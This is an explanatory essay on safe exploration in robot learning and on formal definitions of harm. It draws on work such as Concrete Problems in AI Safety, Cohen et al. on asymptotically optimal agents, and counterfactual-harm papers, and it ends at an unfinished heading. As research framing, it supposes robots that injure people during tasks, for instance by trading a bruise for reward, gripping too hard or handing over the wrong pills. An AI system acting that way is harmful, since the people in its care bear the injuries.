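# How a robot could learn what harm is without causing it

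## The problem: a robot must know what hurts before it acts

A robot that works near people needs a usable concept of injury, so that it can recognise which movements would damage somebody's body before it makes them. Engineers can write part of this concept into the robot as fixed rules. But modern robots learn much of what they can do by trying actions while a training program adjusts their behaviour to the results. This is a reasonable method for many household skills, such as folding towels, where mistakes do little harm. A robot that learned how hard it may squeeze an arm in the same way would injure people by squeezing too hard. The problem is to find another source for the concept, or a way of practising so cautious that nobody gets badly hurt.

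Injury here means physical damage to a body, such as a bruise, a burn or a fracture. Harm is broader and means making someone worse off, usually compared with what would otherwise have happened. A robot that misplaces an old man's hearing aid harms him without injuring him.

A robot can damage itself or injure people while it learns. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions both dangers together, but they differ a good deal. A robot that falls down the stairs can register the fall with its own sensors, and a technician can replace a broken motor so that it can try again. If it breaks a person's wrist, it can't feel the injury, the wrist can't be replaced, and the person may never have agreed to the experiment. What follows is mainly about injury to people. It discusses robots that crash or fall over where the methods for protecting them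 also apply to people.

### How near the robots are

Most robots in use are still single-purpose factory machines. Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, are far less common, but their number is growing fast. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts 2024 shipments at about 2,500. In the first nine months of 2026, manufacturers shipped more than 38,000, according to a count by the research firm Counterpoint, reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

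It is less clear what these machines are used for. Counterpoint Research's *global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent yoy in h1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data production and research. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, assigned more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses. The two claims may be compatible, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for its customers could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

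Robots are only beginning to enter homes. The American company 1X (2026) sold its whole first-year output of NEO home robots, more than 10,000 machines, in five days and planned the first deliveries for 2026. At first, NEO can do only basic chores alone, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. For unfamiliar work, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset steers it remotely, and 1X has initially blocked cooking. In China, PrimeBOT began handing personal robots to buyers on 1 October 2026 and had built 10,000 of them by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, recently guessed that robots are five to ten years away from daily life.

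Rachman and colleagues use a calculation to show why the final improvements in a robot's reliability are slow. Building a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes. In a home, some of those movements will reach a person.

### How a learning robot works

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error, and it runs as a loop. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the angles of its joints, the cup on the table and the man in the chair. The robot observes only part of this, through its cameras and touch sensors. A *policy*, now usually a neural network, turns the observations so far into probabilities for the next action, and the robot carries out one action. It then receives a new observation and a *reward*,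 a single number that scores the step. The training program adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and the loop repeats, often millions of times.

The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is usually a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1. Because of γ, a reward (or a penalty) counts for less the later it arrives.

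A designer usually chooses the robot's reward, and harm reduces that reward only if the designer has included a penalty for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but a robot can damage many things in a room in many ways, and it may not be feasible to list them all and set a penalty for each.

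Subtracting points for harm also lets the robot trade harm for reward. If it loses 10 points for a bruise and gains 11 for getting the old man dressed on time, the policy with the highest score bruises him whenever that is the only way to be on time. Designers can rule out this kind of trade by imposing a *constraint*, a limit the robot must keep to however much reward it would gain by breaking it. Somebody still has to decide where the limit lies, and the robot still has to recognise when it is close to it.

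The most versatile robots now rely largely on two kinds of large AI model. A *vision-language model*, which developers train on text and images, can answer questions about a scene, such as whether the cup on the counter is full or whose name is on a box. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction such as "bring me the cup" into movements of the arm and hand. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family includes models of this kind. Because answers and movements are separate outputs, a system can correctly describe a cup as dangerously hot and still contain nothing that makes its arm keep the cup away from a person.

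The two kinds are no longer clearly separate. OpenAI built its Astra model for language and general reasoning, not for controlling robots. When connected to a robotic arm and given video from the robot's point of view, Astra taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Developers have also begun to combine vision-language-action models with *world models*, which learn to predict what will happen after an action.

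### Three ways to hurt an old man

A home robot might help an old man who lives with his wife by steadying him when he stands up, making his tea and fetching his medicine. Developers envision similar uses. Rachman and colleagues open with an imagined care home of 2036 in which humanoids hand out coffee and a resident asks one for water to take with her pills. Each of the home robot's three jobs can go wrong, and they differ in what the robot could notice and when.

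The man rises from his chair, and the robot takes hold of his forearm and squeezes too hard. The damage is immediate and can range from discomfort to a bruise to a broken bone. The robot has some means of sensing it. The fingertips of one recent home robot, the Figure 03, register forces as small as three grams, according to the lawyer's survey of home-robot liability at Mondaq, which lists gripping too hard among the dangers that makers should warn buyers about. The man may also cry out or pull away. But the robot can't just hold him as lightly as possible, because he could slip out of a loose grip and fall. The safe amount of force also depends on the person, since a grip that would leave no mark on his grandson may bruise him.

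A robot makes tea with water that has just boiled and hands the cup to a man. If he spills it or drinks it at once, he will be burned within moments. Force readings are little help, because a cup of scalding tea weighs the same as a cup of lukewarm tea and the handover feels identical until he drops it. Touch may not be enough either. People easily notice small differences in the temperature of things they pick up, but the roboticist Ludovic Righetti of New York University told the Hindustan Times that robotic hands cannot match human ones for sensitivity. The danger is still visible before anyone is hurt, because the kettle clicked off a minute ago, steam is rising, and nobody has added milk. A robot that could connect those facts with burns would not need to see someone get burned first.

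A man asks a robot for his pills, and it brings him his wife's. The handover itself goes well. The robot's grip is gentle, the water is cool, and the man says thank you. Hours later he may feel faint, or his blood pressure may drop and he may fall, or nothing visible may happen for weeks. The robot's force and temperature sensors register none of this. If the robot finds him on the floor that evening, nothing it observes there connects his fall to the box of pills it took from a shelf that morning.

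Discounting makes the pills case even harder. With one step per second and γ set at 0.99, a penalty that arrives six hours later is multiplied by less than 10⁻⁹⁴, so it has almost no effect on the sum. A designer can fix this by moving γ closer to 1, but that does not supply the missing observation. The robot makes the same movement whether it delivers the right pills or the wrong ones. It can tell them apart only by the name on the label and some knowledge of what medicines do to people they weren't prescribed for.

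### From Asimov's law to safe exploration

In a 1942 short story, Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics, which remain the best-known statement of what a robot owes to people. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The story itself exposes flaws in the laws, and later writers have found more. A learning robot faces an earlier problem, because the First Law is written for a machine that already understands the word "injure" and does not include any account of how it came to understand it. Computer scientists began to work seriously on the law in the 1990s, when Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni wrote a formal version for software agents.

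Amodei and colleagues gave the learning problem its modern form in 2016, under the name "safe exploration". Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on current information, in order to learn more. An agent that learns by itself has to explore some of the time, or it would repeat the first passable behaviour it found. Exploration is both useful and dangerous because the agent does not yet understand what its actions will do. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

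The standard methods of exploration don't account for this. An agent using epsilon-greedy usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. With ε at 1%, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would make about a hundred of them at random. Another method, R-max, assumes that untried actions lead to the best possible reward, so the agent seeks them out. In a video game the worst result is a lost life, but a robot exploring this way could hurt someone. Amodei and colleagues add that cleverer methods, which follow one exploratory plan for a long time, could do more damage than random movements, because an agent that follows a bad plan consistently gets further with it.

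They thought the problem should be solvable, because a little prior knowledge often helps a lot. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see which is safer. In practice, engineers often supplied that knowledge by hand. For instance, a learning helicopter can carry a fixed routine that overrides its policy and gains height whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. A cap on the force of a robot's grip would be a similar rule. A complete list of rules for a kitchen and a medicine cabinet is much harder to imagine.

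"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests more general approaches for such cases, including expert demonstrations, practice in simulators and free exploration inside a region where even the worst action does limited damage. A robot could also check risky moves with a person, but it may make too many exploratory moves, or make them too quickly, for anyone to judge.

Two years later, Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, made the demand more precise. They observed that most reinforcement learning research took place in simulation, where no outcome is unacceptable because someone can always restart the program. In the real world, some outcomes are so bad that an agent has to avoid them altogether. Their examples include a robot that injures a bystander and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients, which is close to the case of the pills. They concluded that the agent "needs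 to learn about unsafe states without visiting them". For a robot among people, an unsafe state is one in which someone is being damaged or nobody can prevent the damage any longer. In the case of the tea, the state is already unsafe when the cup begins to tip over the man's lap, before the tea touches his skin.

Careful experiment is not enough, because the robot has to be right about situations it has never been in. The same paper explains why that is difficult. Leike and colleagues wanted to replace the hand-written reward with a *reward model*, a learned predictor of how good or bad people would judge a situation to be. To steer an agent away from disasters, such a model must be accurate about disasters the agent has not yet caused. But machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs that resemble their training data, and a robot that has never scalded anyone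 has no scalds in its own data. Leike and colleagues saw no principled solution, but suggested that the agent could detect when a situation is unfamiliar and hand over to a human operator, or that developers could widen the training data until it covers every case that matters.

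## Why trial and error cannot teach harm by itself

A robot that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it. Penalties and constraints change how the robot uses what it has learned, but they don't help it learn about the danger any sooner.

A definition of risk from Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, makes this easy to see. They pick out a set Φ of *error states*, which are dangerous or undesirable to enter and which end the robot's run. The risk of a policy, starting from a state x, is the probability that a robot following the policy ever enters one of them:

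ρ(x) = P(xᵢ ∈ Φ for some i, given x₀ = x)

where x₀, x₁, x₂ … are the states the robot passes through. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the pressure rises too far. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to enter the explosion in the same sum, particularly when human lives are at stake. The designer therefore sets a threshold for the risk and looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays below it. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the error states to cover injury to anything outside the learning system, which takes in the old man in his chair.

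To learn the risk, the robot receives a second signal alongside its reward. This signal is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 at every other step. Geibel and Wysotzki don't discount it, so an accident counts in full however late it comes. But until the first accident the signal is always 0, so its average gives every grip the robot has tried a risk of 0, including one that breaks a bone once in a thousand times.

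García and Fernández tried this method in a simulation in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and the pole can be stood up again after each fall. They set the learner to minimise only risk and started it from a safe policy, but it still took around 6,000 episodes to learn the risk function. They point out that a robot exploring at random, without prior knowledge, has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad.

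### Heaven or Hell

Cleverness alone cannot guarantee that a learner avoids its first accident, though a cleverer learner might need fewer of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a small puzzle called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way back. The learner cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand.

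Suppose a robot finds two unmarked boxes of pills. One box would cure a sick old man and the other would kill him, and the robot can learn which is which only by giving him a pill and watching. Say it chooses the left box with probability p. It kills him with probability p if the deadly pills are on the left, and with probability 1 − p if they are on the right. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so whatever p is, there is an arrangement of the boxes in which the robot does no better than a coin toss. Watching the result doesn't help, because by then the robot has already given him the pill. If the robot gives him nothing, it doesn't poison him, but he stays ill and it never learns which box would have cured him.

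*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an older, quantitative version of this argument. Over m rounds with a reward of at most 1 in each, a learner that knows which world it is in collects m, but any fixed strategy chosen without that knowledge collects 0 in at least one world.

The puzzle is artificial, since a real robot nearly always has some information, such as a label. But that information must come from somewhere other than trying the pills. Plaut and colleagues group earlier research by which of three assumptions it makes to escape the puzzle.

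Most researchers assume that a learner can recover from its errors, either because someone resets it from time to time or because it can get from any situation to any other. But a robot that breaks someone's wrist cannot undo the injury. Judging the learner only against the best it could still do from its present position relies on the same assumption, though less obviously. A learner trapped in Hell, where every action is equally bad, would count as a success. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* counts the fatal choice as a single wrong decision and calls this fairer, in a sense, to a learner that had too little information, but it is no fairer to a person harmed by that choice.

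Other researchers give the learner prior knowledge, either by telling it exactly which actions are catastrophic or by giving it one policy they know to be safe. A smaller group, including Plaut and colleagues, gives the learner a mentor, which is a person or trusted system that shows it the safe action when it asks. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

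Every way of teaching a robot about harm without injuring people relies on recoverable errors, prior knowledge, outside help, or a combination of these. Simulators make errors recoverable. Force limits that engineers have measured and written records of past injuries are prior knowledge. People who demonstrate a task or stop a bad movement provide outside help. A robot that practises cautiously, starting from a few actions that its makers know to be safe, begins with prior knowledge and adds to it.

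### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

Heaven or Hell involves a single choice. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to a learner that never stops exploring.

They study a guarantee called *asymptotic optimality*. At each step the learner receives a reward between 0 and 1. The value of its policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on. In the strong form of the guarantee, the gap between this value and the best value the learner could achieve shrinks to 0 over time, with probability 1, in any computable environment. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. The best achievable value depends on the learner's current situation, so a learner that has already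 fallen into a trap can still meet the guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this seemingly modest requirement is ruinous under the No Heaven assumption, which is that the learner's value never approaches 1 in its actual environment. The learner may often receive the maximum reward, but it cannot keep collecting nearly the maximum permanently. A home robot that sometimes drops a cup or brings the tea late would meet this condition.

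The proof first shows that the learner has to keep trying everything. Suppose that a robot has squeezed forearms at full strength n times, with bad results, and then stops for good. Now suppose there is another world where everything the robot experiences is the same, but squeeze number n + 1 would bring maximum reward forever. A program could describe this world, so the guarantee that the robot will eventually do as well as possible has to hold there too. But the robot never notices a difference between the two worlds, so it stops squeezing in both. In the second world its value stays below 1, although one more squeeze would raise it to 1. A robot that gives up any course of action for good therefore loses the guarantee. To keep it, the robot has to return infinitely often to every course of action that a program could specify, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

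Suppose a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some short course of action would cause an event, such as the robot's own destruction, with a probability of at least ε. The robot will try that course again and again, and after N separate attempts the chance that the event has not happened is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε at one in a thousand and 10,000 attempts, that is about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps shrinking towards 0 with further attempts. So, with probability 1, either the event happens or the robot eventually stops having such opportunities. This is their Theorem 1. They call a robot that can no longer reach its own destruction "incapacitated", because an advanced machine without any means of destroying itself has lost much of its power to act. They add that even a pen gives people this capacity, as staff in mental hospitals know.

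The theorem holds for any event that would show up in the robot's history of actions, observations and rewards, so "the robot gets destroyed" can be replaced with "the robot crushes an old man's arm". Losing the opportunity to crush an arm would be welcome, since a robot whose motors are too weak to do it can safely try every grip it has. Mistakes with pills are harder to prevent this way, because a robot that can carry the right box can also carry the wrong one.

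The theorem is weak as a forecast about actual robots. It describes what happens in unlimited time and doesn't give a date. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day will make 36.5 million in ten years, and the theorem doesn't predict what will have happened by then. It also applies only to learners that cannot rule out any computable world in advance, even one in which the thousandth crushed arm leads to Heaven, and a manufacturer has no reason to want a robot that treats such worlds as possible.

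A learner can also give up the guarantee and stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that weighs its hypotheses by Bayes' rule. It can take a safe action that always gives a reward of ½, or a gamble that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. At first it thinks there is an even chance that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, gambling once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for always playing safe, so some exploration is worthwhile. But if it gambles at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. A further gamble is then worth at most about 0.46, so stopping is better. This decision depends on the learner's initial beliefs. A learner that began with the wrong beliefs about forearms could stop too late, so its safety again comes from prior knowledge.

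The theorem implies that an engineer cannot build a learner that is guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in every possible world and also expect it to stay out of trouble in a dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that research on safe exploration needs a different goal, and they propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves the exploring to a mentor. One of them faced a similar tradeoff as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

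### Counting the injured

A robot with a limited working life cannot learn what harm is by trial and error alone, because harmful accidents are too rare. Suppose one in 10,000 handovers of hot tea burns someone, and the robot needs 30 burns as examples, which is very few for a neural network. It would have to make about 300,000 handovers to get them, and it would hurt 30 people.

At 20 handovers a day, a single robot would need 41 years to collect its examples. A fleet of 10,000 robots that pool their data would need a day and a half, but just as many people would be burned. A lower accident rate wouldn't reduce that number either. If only one handover in a million burned someone, the robots would need 30 million handovers to collect their examples, and they would still burn 30 people. That would teach them about hot tea, but they would have to start again to learn about forearms and pills.

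Suppose instead that the robot already seems safe and its makers want to confirm this. Surgeons have faced a similar problem. When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons reported series of operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication may not have happened yet. If n operations pass without one, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of n operations in a row without a complication is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

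To show that fewer than one handover in 10,000 causes an injury, the makers therefore need about 30,000 handovers without an injury. Even a robot with a true rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than required, would have about a one in four chance of injuring somebody during the test. The calculation also assumes that the injury rate stays the same. If the robot continues to learn, its policy changes, and most of the injury-free handovers will have come from policies it no longer uses. If the test subjects were healthy volunteers, the result is weak evidence of the risk to an old man whose hands shake.

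The 30,000 clean handovers also contain no burns to learn from. The more careful a robot is, the fewer examples of harm it collects, and the less its own experience can teach it about what to avoid. Liaw and Plaut (2025) model this problem mathematically in *Learning When Not to Learn*. At each step, a learner observes a situation and either acts or abstains. If it abstains, it earns 0 and doesn't find out what acting would have done. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that acting earns more than 0 in one fully familiar situation, and that the result of acting changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation.

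Such a learner provably needs caution, because if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that acts on its first step whatever the situation can have an infinite expected loss. But caution isn't always enough. If the learner faces T steps, all in situations at distance T from the familiar one, acting even once may lose LT − 1, while always abstaining gives up T in total if acting was harmless all along. No strategy can then guarantee that the average loss per step shrinks towards 0. A cautious learner can make progress only if some situations are close to those it already knows, and methods that gradually widen a known safe set also depend on this.

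Learners that have accidents may forget them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks, tend to return to catastrophic states from time to time, even in toy problems. As its policy changes, an agent stops visiting the bad states and then forgets them. *Trial without Error* (2017) similarly reports that an agent playing the video game Pong, whose catastrophic moves were always blocked, kept attempting them about once every hundred games. The rate fell only when the experimenters switched off learning.

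These were small game-playing agents, and a developer today could keep every past accident in the training data permanently. That would help with the forgetting, but the accidents would still have to happen first.

### The best case for trial and error

The most encouraging result comes from *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), which argues that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because an action is either safe or unsafe. After each action, the learner receives a *damage signal*, which is 1 if damage occurred and 0 if it did not. In the simplest case, the learner permanently drops an action the first time that action causes damage, and chooses among the rest.

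This rule never discards a perfectly safe action, because one never produces a 1. If the learner keeps trying all the remaining actions, it also finds every unsafe one. If an action causes damage with probability μ, the learner takes it an average of 1/μ times until it first causes damage. Castellano and colleagues call the total number of times the learner takes unsafe actions its *exposure*. On average, exposure is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over all the unsafe actions, which is finite. By contrast, a learner looking for the best action keeps making mistakes without limit, though less and less often.

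Suppose a robot hand has ten grip strengths. Seven never injure anyone, and the other three cause an injury once in 2, once in 10 and once in 10,000 grips. The expected exposure is at most 2 + 10 + 10,000 = 10,012 grips. By the time the robot has found all three unsafe strengths, it has injured exactly three people. This is far better than 30 injuries for hot tea alone, and it would be an excellent result if the only damage were dents in the robot's own casing. But Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that begins without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid unsafe events during training. Here those events are injuries, and what the robot learns from each one protects only the people who come later.

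The example also understates the problem, because hardly anything a robot does near people has a risk of exactly zero. Given enough time, a robot following the strict rule would drop every grip with even a one-in-a-billion chance of injury, and could no longer help the man out of his chair. Castellano and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that tolerates a small rate of damage. It can't drop an action after one accident, since a tolerable action may cause one too, so it collects evidence until a statistical test rejects the action. Suppose the tolerated rate is one injury in 10,000 grips, and the robot may have at most a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a grip with half that rate or less. Their formula then puts the average number of tries for each unsafe grip at up to about 155,000. If the grip is only slightly worse than the tolerated rate, that many tries would injure about 15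 people.

When the safety of an action depends on the situation, the bound on exposure grows with the number of situations multiplied by the number of actions. It also grows with the delay before damage appears. Castellano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that moves around a square with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its positions, headings and steering choices into 28,224 combinations and ran two million episodes, each of which ended with a collision or after 100 steps. The robot later reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary learner was still failing about half the time after 50,000 episodes. The collisions did no harm because they were simulated. A home has many more combinations, partly because the safe grip differs from person to person.

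The proofs also assume that the robot receives a damage signal. The signal has the same value for a bruise and a death, so a robot that follows the rule learns the same thing from both. If the robot brings the old man his wife's pills, it records a 0, for no damage, and keeps the action on its list of safe actions. Before the method can teach the robot anything about pills, somebody has to decide what counts as damage and find a way to tell the robot when it has occurred.

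## What counts as harm

Sending the damage signal whenever somebody is injured is not enough to teach the robot what harm is. Suppose the old man trips on a rug and the robot catches him by the forearm. The grip leaves a bruise, but the fall would have broken his hip, so he is better off. If the signal covers only damage the robot causes, the robot learns to let him fall. If it covers all damage but has the same value for a bruise and a broken hip, the robot has no reason to prefer the bruise.

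Medical treatment raises the same problem. If the man does break his hip, a surgeon will cut open his thigh and may replace part of the bone. A robot that knew only about injury would see the operation as much worse than a bruise. The wrong pills, by contrast, can harm him without leaving a mark.

### Rules for a planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked four questions about Asimov's First Law. How can harm be defined formally? How can a machine avoid it without an impossible amount of computation? What should the machine do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm? And when should it stop a person from harming herself?

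They worked with a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. They assumed that it has complete information about the starting situation, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. They considered scoring every possible state of the world, but the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one, so they gave it two kinds of condition to check instead.

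The stronger kind, *dont-disturb*, covers things the planner must never bring about. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start, Wⱼ the description after action j, and Cθ a condition C applied to particular people or objects, such as "this man's arm is unbruised". A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every such case,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ for every j from 1 to n

where ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the statement on the right. The weaker kind, *restore*, is for tidiness, such as closing drawers. It has to hold only at the end, and it gives way to the goal G:

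if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

A dont-disturb condition therefore outranks the user's orders, and the orders outrank a restore condition.

This works well for the tea. Suppose the condition is that nobody holds a cup unless its contents are cool enough to be safe. If the tea is still hot, the planner finds that handing over the cup would break the condition. It can then add a step to cool the tea, look for another plan, or refuse. A similar condition could forbid giving anyone another person's medicine. In both cases, the designer already knew about the danger and wrote a condition to prevent it.

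The fall is a harder case because the man can fall by himself. If only the robot could change the world, it could satisfy every dont-disturb condition by doing nothing, but that is no longer true here. A condition that protects his arm from bruises would forbid a catch that bruises it, even if he had ordered the robot never to let him fall. The condition also protects only what is intact at the start, so a second, worse bruise on the same arm would not violate it.

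Weld and Etzioni knew that inaction can be dangerous too. They suggested extending the conditions to other people's actions, but expected users to find such a vigilant machine extremely annoying. It might also neglect its work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent. They left open whether such conditions are the right way to represent harm. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) gives a later formal version of the First Law, which begins with an agent whose only preferences are to prevent another agent from coming to harm. Such an agent needs a way to recognise harms that nobody has listed.

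### Better or worse than what?

Many philosophers define harm by comparison. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not been performed. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. The harm done by action a, in situation x and with outcome y, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

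Here ā is a *default action* to compare with, such as doing nothing. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have had, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. U is the person's utility, a number for how well off he is. The max means that only outcomes in which he would have been better off add to the harm. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

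Say the man's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.9 with a bruise and 0.2 with a broken hip. The robot grabs him and bruises him. If he would certainly have broken his hip otherwise, the harm is 0. If he had a 20% chance of steadying himself, the harm is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02 and the benefit is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.56.

Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. A robot that maximises only expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

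Out of 100 patients on treatment 1, 60 are cured and 20 of the remaining 40 recover on their own, so 80 survive. The 20 who die would also have died without treatment. On treatment 2, 80 also survive, but if the allergy is equally common among patients who would and would not have recovered untreated, 10 of the 20 who die would have lived without treatment. The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so the net gain is 0.3 for both, which matches the rise in survival from 50% without treatment to 80% with it. Doctors prefer treatment 1, although the survival rates alone give no reason to choose it.

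The designer can build in this preference by subtracting λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ sets how much extra weight it receives. Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but reduced the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

The result depends on the default action. If the robot forgets the man's pills, he is no worse off than if it had stayed on its charger, but he is worse off than if it had done its job. Similarly, a doctor who neglects a patient harms him, because the default for a doctor is standard care, while a passer-by with no duty to treat him merely fails to help. Somebody has to choose the default, because the formula doesn't specify it.

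### When someone else would have done it anyway

Suppose the robot gives the man his wife's pills just before his wife, who has misread the label, would have handed him the same box. He would have swallowed the same pills if the robot had done nothing, so compared with doing nothing, the robot has caused no harm, although it has poisoned him. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. In a well-known example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack barely shortened his life, but it seems wrong to say that it did him no harm.

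Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, respond with a stricter account of causation and a *default utility* d, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if

- his utility in the actual outcome is below d, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation is to change the action while holding some of the other facts as they actually were. The wife did not actually give the man the pills. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the robot's delivery, he is not poisoned, so the robot caused the poisoning and harmed him.

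The default utility distinguishes harming someone from failing to do him a favour. A customer who doesn't tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but not in a European country where tips are unusual.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a case much like the fall. A self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and has no time to alert its driver, Bob, so it steers into a safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. By their definition the car harmed Bob. They distinguish this from *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would have left him at least as well off. Doing nothing would have been worse, so the car did no strict harm. Bob replies that if it had alerted him, he could have avoided both collisions. If he is right and alerting him is one of the options considered, the car did strictly harm him. The old man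 could say the same if the robot could have caught him round the waist without bruising him.

Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption differently, by measuring harm along one causal path and ignoring the effect of the robot's delivery on what the wife does. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the analyst too free to choose the path. Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a drowning soldier whose officer doesn't try to save him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died either way, but the causal definition counts the officer's inaction as a harm, because it lets us suppose that the officer tries and the first sharpshooter still doesn't fire.

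Neither side has a rule that settles every case without further judgement. But before a robot acts, the range of options it considers matters more than the dispute over blame. It should bring the right pills and warn the wife about the box, whichever definition is correct.

### An injury record does not show harm

Both definitions depend on what would otherwise have happened, which no sensor can record. A bruised forearm looks the same in a photograph whether the robot's grip prevented a fall or the robot just squeezed too hard. Even a complete record of injuries would therefore not show which ones were harms.

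More data cannot fully solve this, because nobody can both give a patient the treatment and withhold it to compare the outcomes. A trial with millions of patients could establish that 50% survive untreated and 80% survive on treatment 2. But the 20% who die on the treatment might all have died anyway, or they might all have lived without it. The expected harm could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and the figure of 0.1 follows only from the assumption about the allergy.

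The robot needs a model of what causes the outcomes. A doctor who recognises an allergic reaction knows that the disease did not kill the patient, and a robot that can predict how a body falls can estimate whether the man would have hit the floor. Injury records are still useful, since an injury such as a scald from hot tea rarely prevents anything worse. But the robot has to combine them with predictions about what would happen if it acted differently.

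Richens and colleagues prove that this difficulty extends to rewards. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including a reward model trained on people's approval. If the person's wellbeing depends enough on outcomes, and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default action, some change in the probabilities of the outcomes will make a policy that maximises this objective needlessly harmful. Retraining the agent with the same objective doesn't help. The theorem doesn't show that a home robot is likely to meet such a change, but it does mean that labels based on human judgements of undesirable actions may stop matching harm when circumstances change. Measured force and pain limits indicate when a grip will hurt, but not whether the benefit justifies the pain.

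### Protecting what a person can do

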